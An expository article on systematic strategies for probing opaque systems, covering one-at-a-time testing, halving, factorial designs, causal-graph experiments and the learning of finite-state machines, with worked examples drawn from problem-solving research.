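# Systematic exploration strategies for learning the structure of opaque systems

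## What it means to probe an opaque system

An opaque system, which engineers usually call a black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot. Principia Cybernetica Web's encyclopedia entry *Black Box Method* describes the standard case, in which an engineer must find out by experiment what a sealed piece of equipment does. The entry adds that a linguist is in much the same position, because knowledge of brain tissue does not help explain how people produce speech. An AI agent (an AI model that pursues a task through several steps, often with tools and memory) is opaque to nearly everyone who uses one.

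A small example is a task from the OECD's 2012 Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which gave 15-year-olds a simulated air conditioner with three sliders, known only as the top, central and bottom controls. A student moves the sliders, clicks "Apply" and reads the temperature and humidity, then draws lines in a diagram to show which slider controls what. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) print part of one student's log in *Statistical Analysis of Complex Problem-Solving Process Data*. After half a minute, the student set the top slider to 2, left the other two at zero and clicked. Three seconds later, the student set all three to zero and clicked again, then reset the panel and ran another trial with everything at zero. After some further steps, just before the one-minute mark, the student correctly linked the top control to temperature and the other two to humidity.

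Another student might have pushed all three sliders at once, seen both readings move, and learned very little. Which changes should a person make to learn how such a system works?

### Terms

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), one of the founding textbooks on systems of this kind, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined an input as a place where the experimenter may force changes that affect the system's behavior, and an output as a place where the experimenter observes changes. On the air conditioner, the sliders are inputs and the two readings are outputs. The list of inputs is rarely this short or obvious. For a living organism, Ashby wrote, the inputs include every variable whose change directly affects the organism, and an experimenter may not know them all.

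The causal structure of a system is which variables affect which others, in what direction and how strongly. For the air conditioner, it consists of three arrows, each with a strength. Here it covers only the variables a person can see, so many different arrangements of parts inside the casing could produce the same three arrows.

An intervention is a change that a person makes to an input. In an observation, the person only watches the input vary, and the causes of that variation can mislead. Office workers switch on a fan when the room is hot, so somebody who only kept records would find that the fan runs in warm rooms and might suspect that it heats them. Switching the fan on at times picked in advance removes that source of error. A probe is one intervention made in order to learn, together with the response that the person observes. On the panel, a probe is one click of "Apply" and one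 look at the readings.

Confounding occurs when two possible causes change together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. A student who always moves the central and bottom sliders together will see the humidity change but not know whether one or both are responsible. An interaction occurs when the effect of one input depends on the setting of another. A lamp with one switch on the wall and another on its cord lights up only when both are on, so flipping either switch while the other is off does nothing. Autonomous change, which much of the literature calls eigendynamics, is change in an output that happens without any input, as when a room cools overnight with the heating off.

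### The equation behind the microworlds

Most of the experiments on this question use microworlds, which are computer-simulated systems that people explore and control. The small ones mostly run on a single kind of equation. For one output $y$ and three inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ it reads:

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b_1 x_{1,t} + b_2 x_{2,t} + b_3 x_{3,t}$$

At each time step $t$, the output's new value is its old value times a constant $a$, plus a weighted sum of the current inputs. Without input, the output stays the same if $a$ is 1, shrinks toward zero if $a$ is between 0 and 1, and grows if $a$ is above 1. The last two cases are autonomous change. Each weight $b$ is how far one unit of its input moves the output in one step. A negative weight moves the output down, and a weight of zero means no arrow runs from that input to that output. Each output has its own equation with its own numbers,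 and in some systems an extra term lets one output affect another.

Schoppek and Fischer (2017), in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, give a worked case from a microworld called Dynamis2, in which participants use three medicines to control the blood levels of three fictitious substances. The equation for the substance Muron is:

$$\text{Muron}_t = 0.1 \times \text{Muron}_{t-1} + 2 \times \text{MedA}_t$$

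Medicine A raises the level of Muron, but a single trial can suggest the opposite. Nine tenths of the Muron disappears at every step, whatever the participant does. Suppose the level is 50 and a participant gives 10 units of medicine A. Decay reduces the level to 5 and the medicine adds 20, so the next level is 25. Anyone who went by this trial alone would conclude that the medicine lowers Muron, but without it the level would have fallen to 5.

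The equation adds the effects of the inputs together, so a unit of medicine A contributes the same amount whether or not the participant also gives medicine B. The lack of interactions between inputs makes these systems easy to construct and score, but it limits how far findings carry over to systems where inputs do interact. *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data* explains that researchers can also build such tasks as finite state automata, which suit qualitative variables, while linear equations suit quantitative ones. One example is a ticket machine that moves from one screen to another depending on which button a customer presses.

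### A MicroDYN item from the participant's side

MicroDYN is a test made of microworlds that run on these linear equations, usually with up to three inputs and three outputs. The PISA air conditioner follows its design. *Taking a Closer Look* (Stadler, Fischer and Greiff, 2019) describes an item in which the participant plays the coach of a handball team. The inputs are three kinds of training, called A, B and C, and the outputs are the players' motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. At the start, the participant doesn't know how these are connected.

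The participant first explores freely, choosing an amount of each training, clicking "Apply" and watching the outputs. The log that Stadler and colleagues print runs as follows:

| Training A | Training B | Training C | Motivation | Power of throw | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 19 | 17 |

The columns show that training C raised the power of the throw by two points, and training A then raised both power and exhaustion by two. If motivation started at 15 like the other outputs, training B raised it by two. Motivation stayed at 17 after training B stopped, so this system's outputs appear to hold their values (the share $a$ is 1). The participant enters such conclusions as arrows in a diagram at the bottom of the screen.

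In Schoppek and Fischer's version of the test, participants explore the system for at most 180 seconds. They are then given target values for the outputs and have 90 seconds and up to four consecutive steps to reach them. The diagram earns two points if it has no errors and one point if it has a single missing or extra arrow. Steering earns two points if every output ends within one unit of its target and one point if only some do. Each item takes about five minutes, and participants complete several with different cover stories.

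Test designers can make items harder by choosing different kinds of effect, which Funke (2014) lists in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving*. An input may affect a single output. It may also affect several, as training A does, and several inputs may affect the same output, as A and C both affect the power of the throw. Outputs may also affect one another or change by themselves. Difficulty also depends on how far the hidden structure surprises the participant, which designers control less well. A participant who assumes that hard training tires players may draw that arrow without testing it. Designers therefore often prefer labels such as "controller 2", which don't suggest any effects.

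These systems are deliberately small. Funke points out that a person can analyze one completely in about three minutes, but cannot do so with a large microworld such as Tailorshop, where the participant runs a shirt business for twelve simulated months and decides on the number of workers, the advertising budget and much else. Tailorshop has too many variables to test in the time available, so participants fall back on what they already believe about wages and prices. Most systems outside the laboratory are closer to Tailorshop in this respect, including Funke's two examples, a marriage and a national school system.

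### The strategies, and where VOTAT comes from

The handball log is an example of VOTAT ("vary one thing at a time"), in which a person changes one input and holds the rest at a fixed baseline, here zero. Stadler and colleagues credit a student with using VOTAT only if the student has changed every input on its own at least once. Other authors call the strategy "control of variables" or "one factor at a time."

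A zero-input trial, with all inputs at zero, shows what the system does by itself. Schoppek and Fischer use the name PULSE for a version in which the person sets an input, returns everything to zero and waits; other papers use the name NOTAT. Ashby noticed a similar habit among biologists, who might put a piece of meat near an ants' nest and then watch the colony without changing anything else. He thought engineers more often disturbed the input throughout.

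In the change-all strategy, a person alters every input at once without a plan. Halving also changes many inputs together, but it follows a plan. The person switches on half of the remaining candidate causes and checks whether the effect appears, which narrows the search for the few that work. A factorial design tests planned combinations of settings to reveal joint effects. Testing every combination of three on/off inputs takes eight trials. How much each strategy reveals depends on the system, especially on how many inputs matter and whether they interact.

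The idea of isolating one factor is older than the acronym. In the 1950s Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget gave children in Geneva simple physical apparatus, such as a pendulum, and asked what determines how fast it swings. To find out, a child has to change the length of the string while keeping the weight and the push the same. Inhelder and Piaget saw this reasoning as a mark of formal operations, the last of Piaget's four stages of mental development. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* (Molnár and Csapó, 2018) describes controlling variables as the common element in later research on how children come to understand experiments.

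Judith Tschirgi doubted that the skill had to come from understanding formal logic. She thought people might equally well learn it in daily life, by trying to get rid of bad results and repeat good ones. In *Sensible Reasoning* (1980), she gave eight everyday stories to adults and to children in the second, fourth and sixth grades. Several things varied in each story, the outcome was either good or bad, and participants had to choose a test that would show which element had caused the outcome.

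Their choices depended on the outcome. Suppose a cook makes a soup with a new stock, new herbs and a new kind of bean, and suspects that the stock determined how it turned out. If the soup was bad, people at every age tended to replace the stock and keep everything else, which is the logically sound test. If the soup was good, they tended to keep the stock and change the rest. This is a poor test of the stock, since a second soup might be good for other reasons, but it is a reasonable way to get another good soup. Age mainly affected how people removed the suspected ingredient after a bad outcome. Tschirgi also found no relation between the children's choices and their performance on problems about classes and subclasses. This fits her doubt about logic, though a missing correlation is weak evidence about where the skill comes from.

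Microworld researchers credit Tschirgi with VOTAT (vary one thing at a time), but they use it for a somewhat different purpose. Her participants already had a hypothesis about one variable and needed one good test of it. MicroDYN participants start without a hypothesis and have to map the whole system, so VOTAT there means varying each input in turn.

### Learning the structure and reaching a target

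The two halves of a MicroDYN item, drawing the diagram and steering to the target, require different knowledge, and a person can manage the steering without being able to draw the diagram. Suppose the target is to hold Muron at 100. A dose of 45 units of medicine A does this, since a tenth of 100 plus twice 45 makes 100. A participant who tries various doses of all three medicines together may well find that 45 units of each also holds Muron at 100, without learning that medicines B and C have no effect on it. If the target changes to 60, someone who knows the equation can work out the new dose, 27 units of A, but this participant has to start searching again.

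This second participant has what Schoppek and Fischer call input-output knowledge, a memory of particular interventions and the responses to them. Structural knowledge is knowledge of the causal relations. In their model, trial and error may be enough to gain input-output knowledge, and people probably often pick it up without noticing, while structural knowledge takes a strategy such as VOTAT and a good deal of working memory. Structural knowledge helps with a new target in the same system but is useless in a system with a different structure, where a person can still use their knowledge of how to explore.

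Having a target may even hinder learning. *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) replicated Burns and Vollmeyer's earlier finding that people solve such tasks more accurately without a specific goal, and found the same pattern whether people learned by acting or by watching. MicroDYN accordingly withholds its targets until exploration ends. Scores for the diagram and for steering still correlate highly, and researchers often combine them into a single measure of ability, which makes it impossible to identify people who can do one but not the other.

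## Formal analysis: what each testing strategy reveals and how many tests it needs

For a small system, a person with pencil and paper can work out exactly what each strategy reveals. Take two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two outputs, $A$ and $B$, which follow the same kind of equation as the microworlds:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + 2x$$

$$B_{\text{new}} = 0.9B + 3x + y$$

Someone who doesn't know these equations can reset both outputs to 100 before each trial, choose $x$ and $y$, and read the outputs one step later. Four trials would give:

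| $x$ | $y$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

The top row shows the change-all strategy. Both outputs rose, and each rise could be due to either input or both. Doubling both inputs to 20 would not help, because $x$ and $y$ would still change together.

In the next row only $y$ changes, and it affects $B$ even though neither output moves. The zero-input trial in the bottom row shows that $B$ falls to 90 without any input, so the 10 units of $y$ must have raised it by 10, exactly offsetting the decay. The effect of $x$ on $B$ is likewise 30 when measured against the zero-input trial, or 3 per unit, but only 20 when measured against the starting value. VOTAT therefore gives the right weights only if the person compares each trial with what the system does without input.

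The last three rows are enough to find all four weights. A system of this kind with $n$ inputs takes $n+1$ trials, however many outputs it has, because each trial shows every output. It is still unclear whether $B$ decays by a tenth of its level or by a fixed 10 units at each step. Leaving the inputs at zero for one more step settles this, because $B$ falls to 81 in the first case and to 80 in the second.

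A plan that uses both inputs in every trial also works here. Suppose a person sets $x$ and $y$ to 10 and 20, then to 20 and 10, then to 30 and 30. $B$ comes out at 140, 160 and 210, and solving the three simultaneous equations gives 0.9, 3 and 1. In a linear system without noise, then, VOTAT needs as many trials as a well-chosen set of mixed ones. Its advantage is that the person can find the values by subtraction instead of solving simultaneous equations.

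### A few causes among many candidates

One trial per input is cheap with three inputs and slow with many, especially if most of them do nothing. Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019), in *Testing one or multiple*, give the example of a badly labeled fuse box with 20 switches, one of which controls the bedroom light. A person who tries them singly may be lucky on the first test or may need 19. The twentieth switch also takes 19 tests, because after 19 failures it is the only one left. The average is

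$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 19 + 19}{20} = 10.45$$

With halving, the person turns on ten of the 20 switches, then five of the ten that are still candidates, and so on. Twelve of the switches take four tests each to find and the other eight take five, for an average of 4.4. The advantage over one-by-one testing grows with the number of switches. With six switches, halving takes only two thirds of a test fewer on average, while with 1,000 it takes about ten tests and one-by-one testing takes about 500.

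To compare tests in general, Coenen and colleagues use expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a test will bring. Let $C$ stand for the unknown set of working switches, $s$ for the setting that the person tries and $o$ for the outcome. Then

$$\text{EIG}(s) = H(C) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid s)\, H(C \mid s, o)$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(C) = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log_2 P(C_i)$$

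The first term is the uncertainty before the test. The second is the average uncertainty after the test, with each outcome weighted by its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A test with two possible outcomes can't provide more than one bit of information on average.

If exactly one of 20 switches is the right one and all are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. Turning on a single switch identifies the right one with probability 1/20 and otherwise leaves 19 candidates, or 4.25 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.29 bits. Turning on ten switches together always leaves ten candidates, or 3.32 bits, so the gain is 1 bit.

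This changes when more of the switches work. Coenen and colleagues assume that any working switch turns the light on by itself, and that the person knows how many work but not which. They found that the best number of switches to turn on is half when there is one cause, and that it falls quickly toward one as the number of causes rises. Applying their formula to a box of six switches gives:

| Switches that work | Possible sets | Best number to turn on | Expected gain (bits) |
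|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.65 |

A test is most informative when its possible results are closest to equally likely. When five of the six switches work, any two of them are certain to turn on the light, so testing two together provides no information. Halving therefore depends on causal sparsity, which means that few of the candidates affect the outcome. If ten switches work in a box of 20, there are 184,756 possible sets of working switches, and identifying the right one takes about 17.5 bits. No strategy can average fewer than about 17.5 tests in this case, and testing one by one never needs more than 19.

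The formula looks only one test ahead. Coenen and colleagues also built a model that plans the whole sequence and counts the cost of later tests. In sparse systems it allows somewhat more or fewer than half of the switches, but halving remains among its best options. The assumption that no switch blocks another matters more. If the half that contains the working switch also contains one that holds the light off, the light stays dark and the person discards the half with the answer in it. (People shift between the two strategies in the direction the formula prescribes, though some go on testing singly when few switches work.)

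### Inputs that act only together

VOTAT has a blind spot of its own. Recall the lamp with one switch on the wall and another on its cord:

| | Cord switch off | Cord switch on |
|---|---|---|
| **Wall switch off** | dark | dark |
| **Wall switch on** | dark | lit |

A person who uses VOTAT and starts with both switches off tests three of the four combinations. The light stays off in all three, so neither switch seems to do anything. The person never tries turning both switches on together, which is the only combination that turns on the light.

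An equation shows why more care with the same three trials wouldn't help. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let the light $L$ depend on each switch and on the two together:

$$L = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_{12}\, x_1 x_2$$

The three VOTAT trials determine $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, all of which are zero. They carry no information about $b_{12}$, since the product $x_1 x_2$ is zero in every one of them. A 2 by 2 factorial design tests all four combinations, and the interaction follows from the four results:

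$$b_{12} = L_{11} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{00} = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$$

A value other than zero means that changing both inputs does something other than the sum of changing each.

VOTAT's results also depend on the baseline. If the person had started with both switches on, turning off either one would have darkened the lamp, and both would have looked important. If a lamp instead lights when either switch is on, VOTAT reveals both causes when the person starts with both switches off. It reveals neither when the person starts with both on, because the other switch keeps the lamp lit. A VOTAT result of "no effect" holds only for the baseline the person used.

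Full factorial designs get large quickly because each additional two-level input doubles the number of runs. Seven inputs take 128 runs, and 20 take more than a million. Testing every pair of changes instead would take 190 runs for 20 inputs, or 211 with the baseline and single changes included, but it would miss an effect that requires changing three inputs at once.

Fractional factorial designs use a selected part of the full set. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control of Manufacturing Processes* (2008), a lecture course for engineers, works through a design that tests seven factors, A to G, in eight runs. Every factor is at its high level in four runs and at its low level in the other four, so the experimenter can estimate all seven effects, but some effects become indistinguishable. A is at one level in the first four runs, where F and G have the same level, and at the other level in the last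 four, where F and G have opposite levels. If F and G interact, the result therefore looks like an effect of A. An experimenter who uses the design assumes that A is the more likely explanation, and will identify the wrong cause if the interaction produced the result.

### Noise and precision

So far, repeating a trial has always given the same result. Real measurements vary, so it also matters how precisely a set of runs estimates each effect.

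The argument over whether to vary one factor at a time began in agricultural research. In 1926, John Russell, who ran the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, advised that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in *Experiments*, Frey's 2010 lecture slides on experimental design for engineers). Ronald Fisher, a statistician whom Russell had hired, argued the opposite that year. He laid out plots that varied the amount, type and timing of a fertilizer in every combination.

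Fisher's reason was efficiency. Suppose three factors each have two levels, their effects simply add up, and every reading has the same random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a full factorial design with eight runs, factor A is high in four and low in four. The estimate of its effect is the difference between the two averages, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71\sigma$$

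B and C also changed during these runs, but each was high equally often on both sides of the comparison, so their effects cancel. Grouping the same eight readings by B or by C gives the effect of that factor with the same precision.

A one-at-a-time plan can't reuse its readings in this way. To match the factorial design's standard error, it needs four runs at the baseline and four with each factor changed, for a total of 16. Stat-Ease, a company that sells software for designing experiments, gives the same count. Using six runs at the baseline and three for each factor reduces the total to 15. With only eight runs, the one-at-a-time plan has two readings in each condition and a standard error of $\sigma$, about 40 percent larger than the factorial design's.

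The comparison assumes that the factors' effects are additive. If they aren't, the factorial design estimates a factor's average effect across the settings of the others, while the one-at-a-time plan estimates its effect at the baseline. The gain in precision also disappears in a system without noise, such as most microworlds, because one reading is as accurate as the average of four.

### When changing one thing at a time is better

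Statisticians have mostly sided with Fisher, but Frey's slides include some dissent. In 1947 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who wanted to find the settings that give the best result, complained that a factorial design makes observations in regions that may be of no interest. They thought an efficient plan should adjust at each stage to the results of earlier stages. Cuthbert Daniel added in 1973 that scientists who work in single steps see and react to their data sooner. He inferred that where such scientists have learned a good deal, the effects must have been at least three or four times the average random error of a trial. An effect that large shows up in a single comparison, so there is little need for the averaging that makes factorial designs precise.

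Another reason to test one factor at a time is that if testing stops early, the sequence still leaves some usable comparisons, whereas a factorial design may leave its factors confounded. At a farm equipment maker that Frey studied, engineers never finished more than half of the large experiments they had planned. One engineer explained that the team canceled the rest after the third experiment produced a solution that met every need.

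Frey and his colleagues examined an adaptive version of the method. The experimenter takes a first reading, then changes each factor once, in turn, keeping the change if the result improves and reversing it if the result gets worse. This takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ factors, so seven factors take eight runs, as many as the fractional design above.

Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared the two in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, using 66 measured responses from 27 published full factorial experiments. Because those experiments had covered every combination, they could simulate either method on the data with varying amounts of error and measure how good a setting each would have reached. The adaptive method gave more improvement on average when random error was below a quarter of the combined factor effects, or when interactions were above a quarter of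 them. With no error, the adaptive method reached 100 percent of the possible improvement and the fractional design 99 percent when interactions were mild, compared with 86 and 67 percent when they were strong. With mild interactions and the most error in the simulation, the fractional design did better, reaching 75 percent while the adaptive method reached 69.

In 2006, Frey and Wang used a mathematical model to explain why the method does best where interactions are strong, even though it cannot estimate them. When the experimenter tries the second factor, the first is already at its chosen setting, so the comparison includes any interaction between the two. The experimenter keeps the better combination without knowing whether an interaction made it better. The model shows that this procedure tends to pick up helpful interactions throughout the sequence.

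The result is about improvement, however, and the experimenter may end with a good setting but little idea of the causal structure. The adaptive method can also fail to find any improvement. When both switches on the two-switch lamp are off, turning on either one alone doesn't light it, so the experimenter turns each switch back off and never lights the lamp.

Simple comparisons also make errors easier to notice. Frey reports an experiment in which 54 people, nearly all of them working engineers, improved a design using a simulation that contained an error. Of the 27 who changed one factor at a time, 14 noticed the error, compared with only one of the 27 who used a more complex experimental design. A likely reason is that engineers have some idea of what a single change should do, but much less idea of what several changes should do together.

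### Identifying a whole causal graph

In all of these cases, the person knew which variables were inputs and which were outputs. A biologist studying how genes regulate one another doesn't know this, since any gene might affect any other. The task is to find the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments this takes. In each experiment, which is larger than a single probe, the experimenter sets some chosen variables at random and records enough data to tell which variables still vary together. Randomizing a variable removes the arrows that lead into it, because chance now determines its value. Any variable that still varies with it must therefore be downstream.

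An experiment that randomizes exactly one of two variables shows whether an arrow runs from that variable to the other. If it randomizes neither, the data show whether the two are directly linked but may not show in which direction. If it randomizes both, it reveals nothing about the pair. In the worst case, each pair needs two tests. Either each test randomizes only one variable, a different one each time, or one test randomizes a single variable and the other randomizes neither.

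Learning the structure of a system of $N$ variables takes $N-1$ experiments if each experiment randomizes one variable and $N$ is more than two. If each experiment can randomize any number of variables, $\log_2(N) + 1$ experiments, rounded down, are enough. Both figures are the fewest that guarantee an answer. For 8 variables the counts are 7 and 4, and for 1,000 they are 999 and 10.

The second figure comes from a kind of halving. The experimenter numbers eight variables from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomizes one and not the other. All three experiments randomize variable 111, so the experimenter can't see what affects it without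 a fourth experiment, which only observes.

Where an experimenter can randomize at most $k$ variables at once, and $k$ is less than half of $N$, the number becomes

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$$

For 16 variables and a limit of four this is 7 experiments, compared with 15 for single variables and 5 with no limit.

These bounds require the strong assumptions that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, that the sample is not a biased selection, that no chain of arrows leads back to its start, and that the data show without error which variables are independent of each other. Eberhardt and colleagues call their results combinatorial rather than statistical, and suggest comparing practical strategies against them. For systems with unmeasured common causes, they only conjecture that $N$ single-variable experiments, or $2\log_2(N)$ experiments on many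 variables at once, would be enough.

Most graphs need fewer experiments than the worst case. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, proved a later conjecture of Eberhardt's about an experimenter who starts with plenty of observational data. Such data show which variables are directly linked and the direction of some links. The number of experiments still needed depends on the largest group of variables in which every pair has a link of unknown direction. If that group has $\omega$ members, $\log_2 \omega$ experiments, rounded up, are enough. For example, a system of 1,000 variables whose largest such group has four members needs only two experiments.

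Hauser and Bühlmann also simulated 4,000 random systems of 10 to 40 variables. With unlimited data, setting many variables at once revealed the full graph in the fewest experiments, but it required setting slightly more variables in total than picking single variables at random from those with undirected links. With only 50 observations per experiment, targets chosen at random did as well as optimal ones, because choosing targets carefully helps only when there are enough data to read each result correctly.

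### How little of the space single changes reach

Interactions can occur anywhere in the range of possible settings, so it matters how much of that range a strategy covers. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni made a geometric argument about this in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). In sensitivity analysis, modelers vary the inputs of a computer model to find out which ones affect its results.

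Give each input a range of length one, so that three inputs span a cube. A modeler who starts at the center and moves one input at a time to its limits reaches the middle of each face and never a corner. All of these points lie on a sphere that just touches the faces. The share of an $n$-dimensional cube that such a sphere fills is

$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\, \Gamma(n/2 + 1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is about 0.79 for two inputs, 0.52 for three and 0.0025 for ten. For 20 it is about 25 billionths. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, conclude that with ten inputs one-at-a-time testing leaves more than 99.75 percent of the space unexplored. Even that is generous, since the tests lie on a few lines that cross at the center and don't fill the sphere.

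The figure can mislead because any finite set of tests, even at random points, leaves nearly all of a ten-dimensional space untouched. It matters more whether the tests support conclusions about untested points. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis if the model is proven to be linear, because the effects measured at the center then hold everywhere. Additivity would be enough if the modeler tested each input at enough levels to trace any curve in its effect. When inputs interact, the model's behavior near the corners, where most of the space lies, may be unrelated to its behavior along the tested lines.

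The alternative is to vary all inputs together and ask how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. For an input $x_i$ and an output $y$, the usual measure is

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

where $V$ is variance and $E(y \mid x_i)$ is the average output when $x_i$ has a given value and the others vary freely. Apply it to the two-switch lamp, with each switch on half the time at random. The lamp is lit a quarter of the time, so $V(y)$ is 3/16. With the wall switch off the average is zero, and with it on the average is one half, which makes the variance of the averages 1/16. The wall switch therefore accounts for a third of the variation and the cord switch for another third. The last third belongs to their interaction. VOTAT from a baseline of both off would have put all three at zero.

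Modelers know of these methods but often vary one input at a time anyway, and Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons. A model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, though Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage because crashes expose errors. Modelers also trust their baseline and don't like to go far from it. And when only one input changes, any change in the output must have come from that input, which also makes VOTAT attractive in a microworld.

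Repeating VOTAT from several baselines is a compromise between the two. Saltelli and colleagues count one such method, named after Max Morris, among those that explore the whole space. On the lamp, any baseline with the wall switch on would show that the cord switch works. If an input's effect varies from one baseline to the next, the input must interact with another or have a nonlinear effect. The experimenter can then run a small factorial design on that input and the ones it is likely to interact with.

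### The strategies side by side

In the table, $n$ is the number of inputs and $N$ is the number of variables in a causal graph. Except in the last two rows, the counts are for a system without noise, where one reading per setting is enough.

| Strategy | What it identifies | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-all without a plan | The response to one combination of settings | Nothing, but it confounds the inputs | No number of trials guarantees an answer |
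| Zero-input trial | Autonomous change from one starting state | The person can reset the system | 1 trial, plus another step for the form of the decay |
| VOTAT with a zero-input trial | The effect of each input at the baseline | No interactions, if the result is to hold elsewhere | $n + 1$ |
| VOTAT from $r$ baselines | Which effects depend on the setting | Some baseline reaches the settings where inputs interact | $r(n + 1)$ |
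| Halving | The working input, when there is only one | Any cause is enough by itself, and no input blocks another | About $\log_2 n$ |
| Full factorial design, two levels | Every effect and interaction between those levels | The two levels represent the range | $2^n$ |
| Fractional factorial design | The separate effect of each input | The interactions it confounds with them are negligible | As few as $n + 1$ |
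| Adaptive one-factor search | A better setting, with little of the structure | Small error, and single changes that can help | $n + 1$ |
| Randomizing one variable per experiment | The causal graph | No hidden common causes, biased selection or feedback, and ample data | $N - 1$ experiments |
| Randomizing many variables per experiment | The causal graph | The same | $\log_2(N) + 1$ experiments, rounded down |

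## Formal analysis: what testing from outside cannot settle

Each strategy in the table depends on an assumption about the system, such as that its inputs don't interact. A tester can check some of these assumptions by running more trials, but anyone who can only set inputs and read outputs cannot check the others, however well they choose their trials.

### Hidden memory

The two-switch lamp always gives the same response to the same settings, but many devices don't. A turnstile moves only if somebody has paid since the last person went through, so its response to a push depends on what happened earlier. Theorists describe such a device as a finite-state machine. It is always in one of a limited number of internal states (here "paid" and "unpaid"), which the tester can't see. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

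In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can distinguish one such machine from all possible others. Suppose a tester presses a button 1,000 times and a lamp lights every time. A machine with a single state would do this, but so would a machine with 1,001 states that counts the presses and stops lighting the lamp after the 1,000th. For any experiment, there is a second machine that matches the first until the experiment ends and then behaves differently. Moore's result holds even if the tester has many identical copies of the machine, which is as good as being able to reset it.

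The argument relies on machines with more and more states, so it fails if the number of states is limited. If two machines have at most $n$ states each and can ever behave differently when run from their start states, some sequence of at most $2n-1$ inputs reveals the difference. A device with nine bits of memory has at most 512 states, so if it has only one button, 1,023 presses after a reset are enough to determine all its later behavior. No experiment can establish the limit, so the tester has to learn it from another source, such as the device's circuit diagram. Even a known limit may be too high to help. A device with 100 bits of memory, a tiny amount by modern standards, can have about $10^{30}$ states.

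### The combination lock

A machine with very few states can also be hard to learn. For example, a lock might have ten buttons, open after six correct presses in a row, and go back to the start after a wrong one. It has only seven states, one for each number of correct presses from zero to six. But only one of the $10^6$ possible sequences of six presses opens the lock, so trying them in random order takes about 500,000 attempts on average.

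None of the strategies for choosing tests helps much here. A person who uses VOTAT might start from 000000 and change one digit at a time to each of its other nine values. This takes 55 attempts, including the baseline, and finds the code only if it differs from 000000 in at most one place, a chance of about one in 18,000. Halving is impossible because each attempt tests only one code. The first attempt has an expected information gain of about 0.00002 bits, while identifying the code takes 19.9 bits.

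Even a little access to the inside makes the code much easier to find. If the lock clicks after each correct press, the tester can find the digits one at a time in at most 60 attempts. Being able to reset the lock matters just as much, because if it shuts for good after three wrong attempts, the tester can rule out only three of the million codes.

### Learning from queries and counterexamples

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks how the machine responds to one sequence of inputs. A tester who can reset the machine can answer this by trying the sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and asks whether it matches the machine. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence to which the model and the machine respond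 differently. Angluin called a source that can answer both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher."

The learner keeps a table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that takes the machine to some state, each column for a sequence to try from there, and each cell holds the response. The learner treats rows with identical entries as the same state, then looks for reasons to revise this:

1. It extends each known state by one more input. If the resulting row matches no existing state, the learner has found a new one.
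2. It compares rows that look the same. If one further input leads from them to rows that differ, they must be different states, and the learner adds a column that separates them.
3. When neither check finds anything, the table describes a complete machine, which the learner submits as an equivalence query. A counterexample means that at least one state is still missing, so the learner adds it to the table and starts again.

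Learning a machine with $n$ states therefore takes at most $n$ submissions. The review article *Model Learning* reports that the most efficient algorithms in use still follow Angluin's approach. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, notes many applications in the design and verification of systems.

On the combination lock, the learner first tries each of the ten buttons once. The lock stays shut, so the table describes a device with one state that never opens. The table passes both checks, and the learner submits this model. The counterexample has to be a sequence that opens the lock. Once the learner has the code, the table grows to 71 rows and six columns, and at most 426 trials reveal all seven states and what every button does in each. Without the counterexample, the learner would have had to try up to a million codes.

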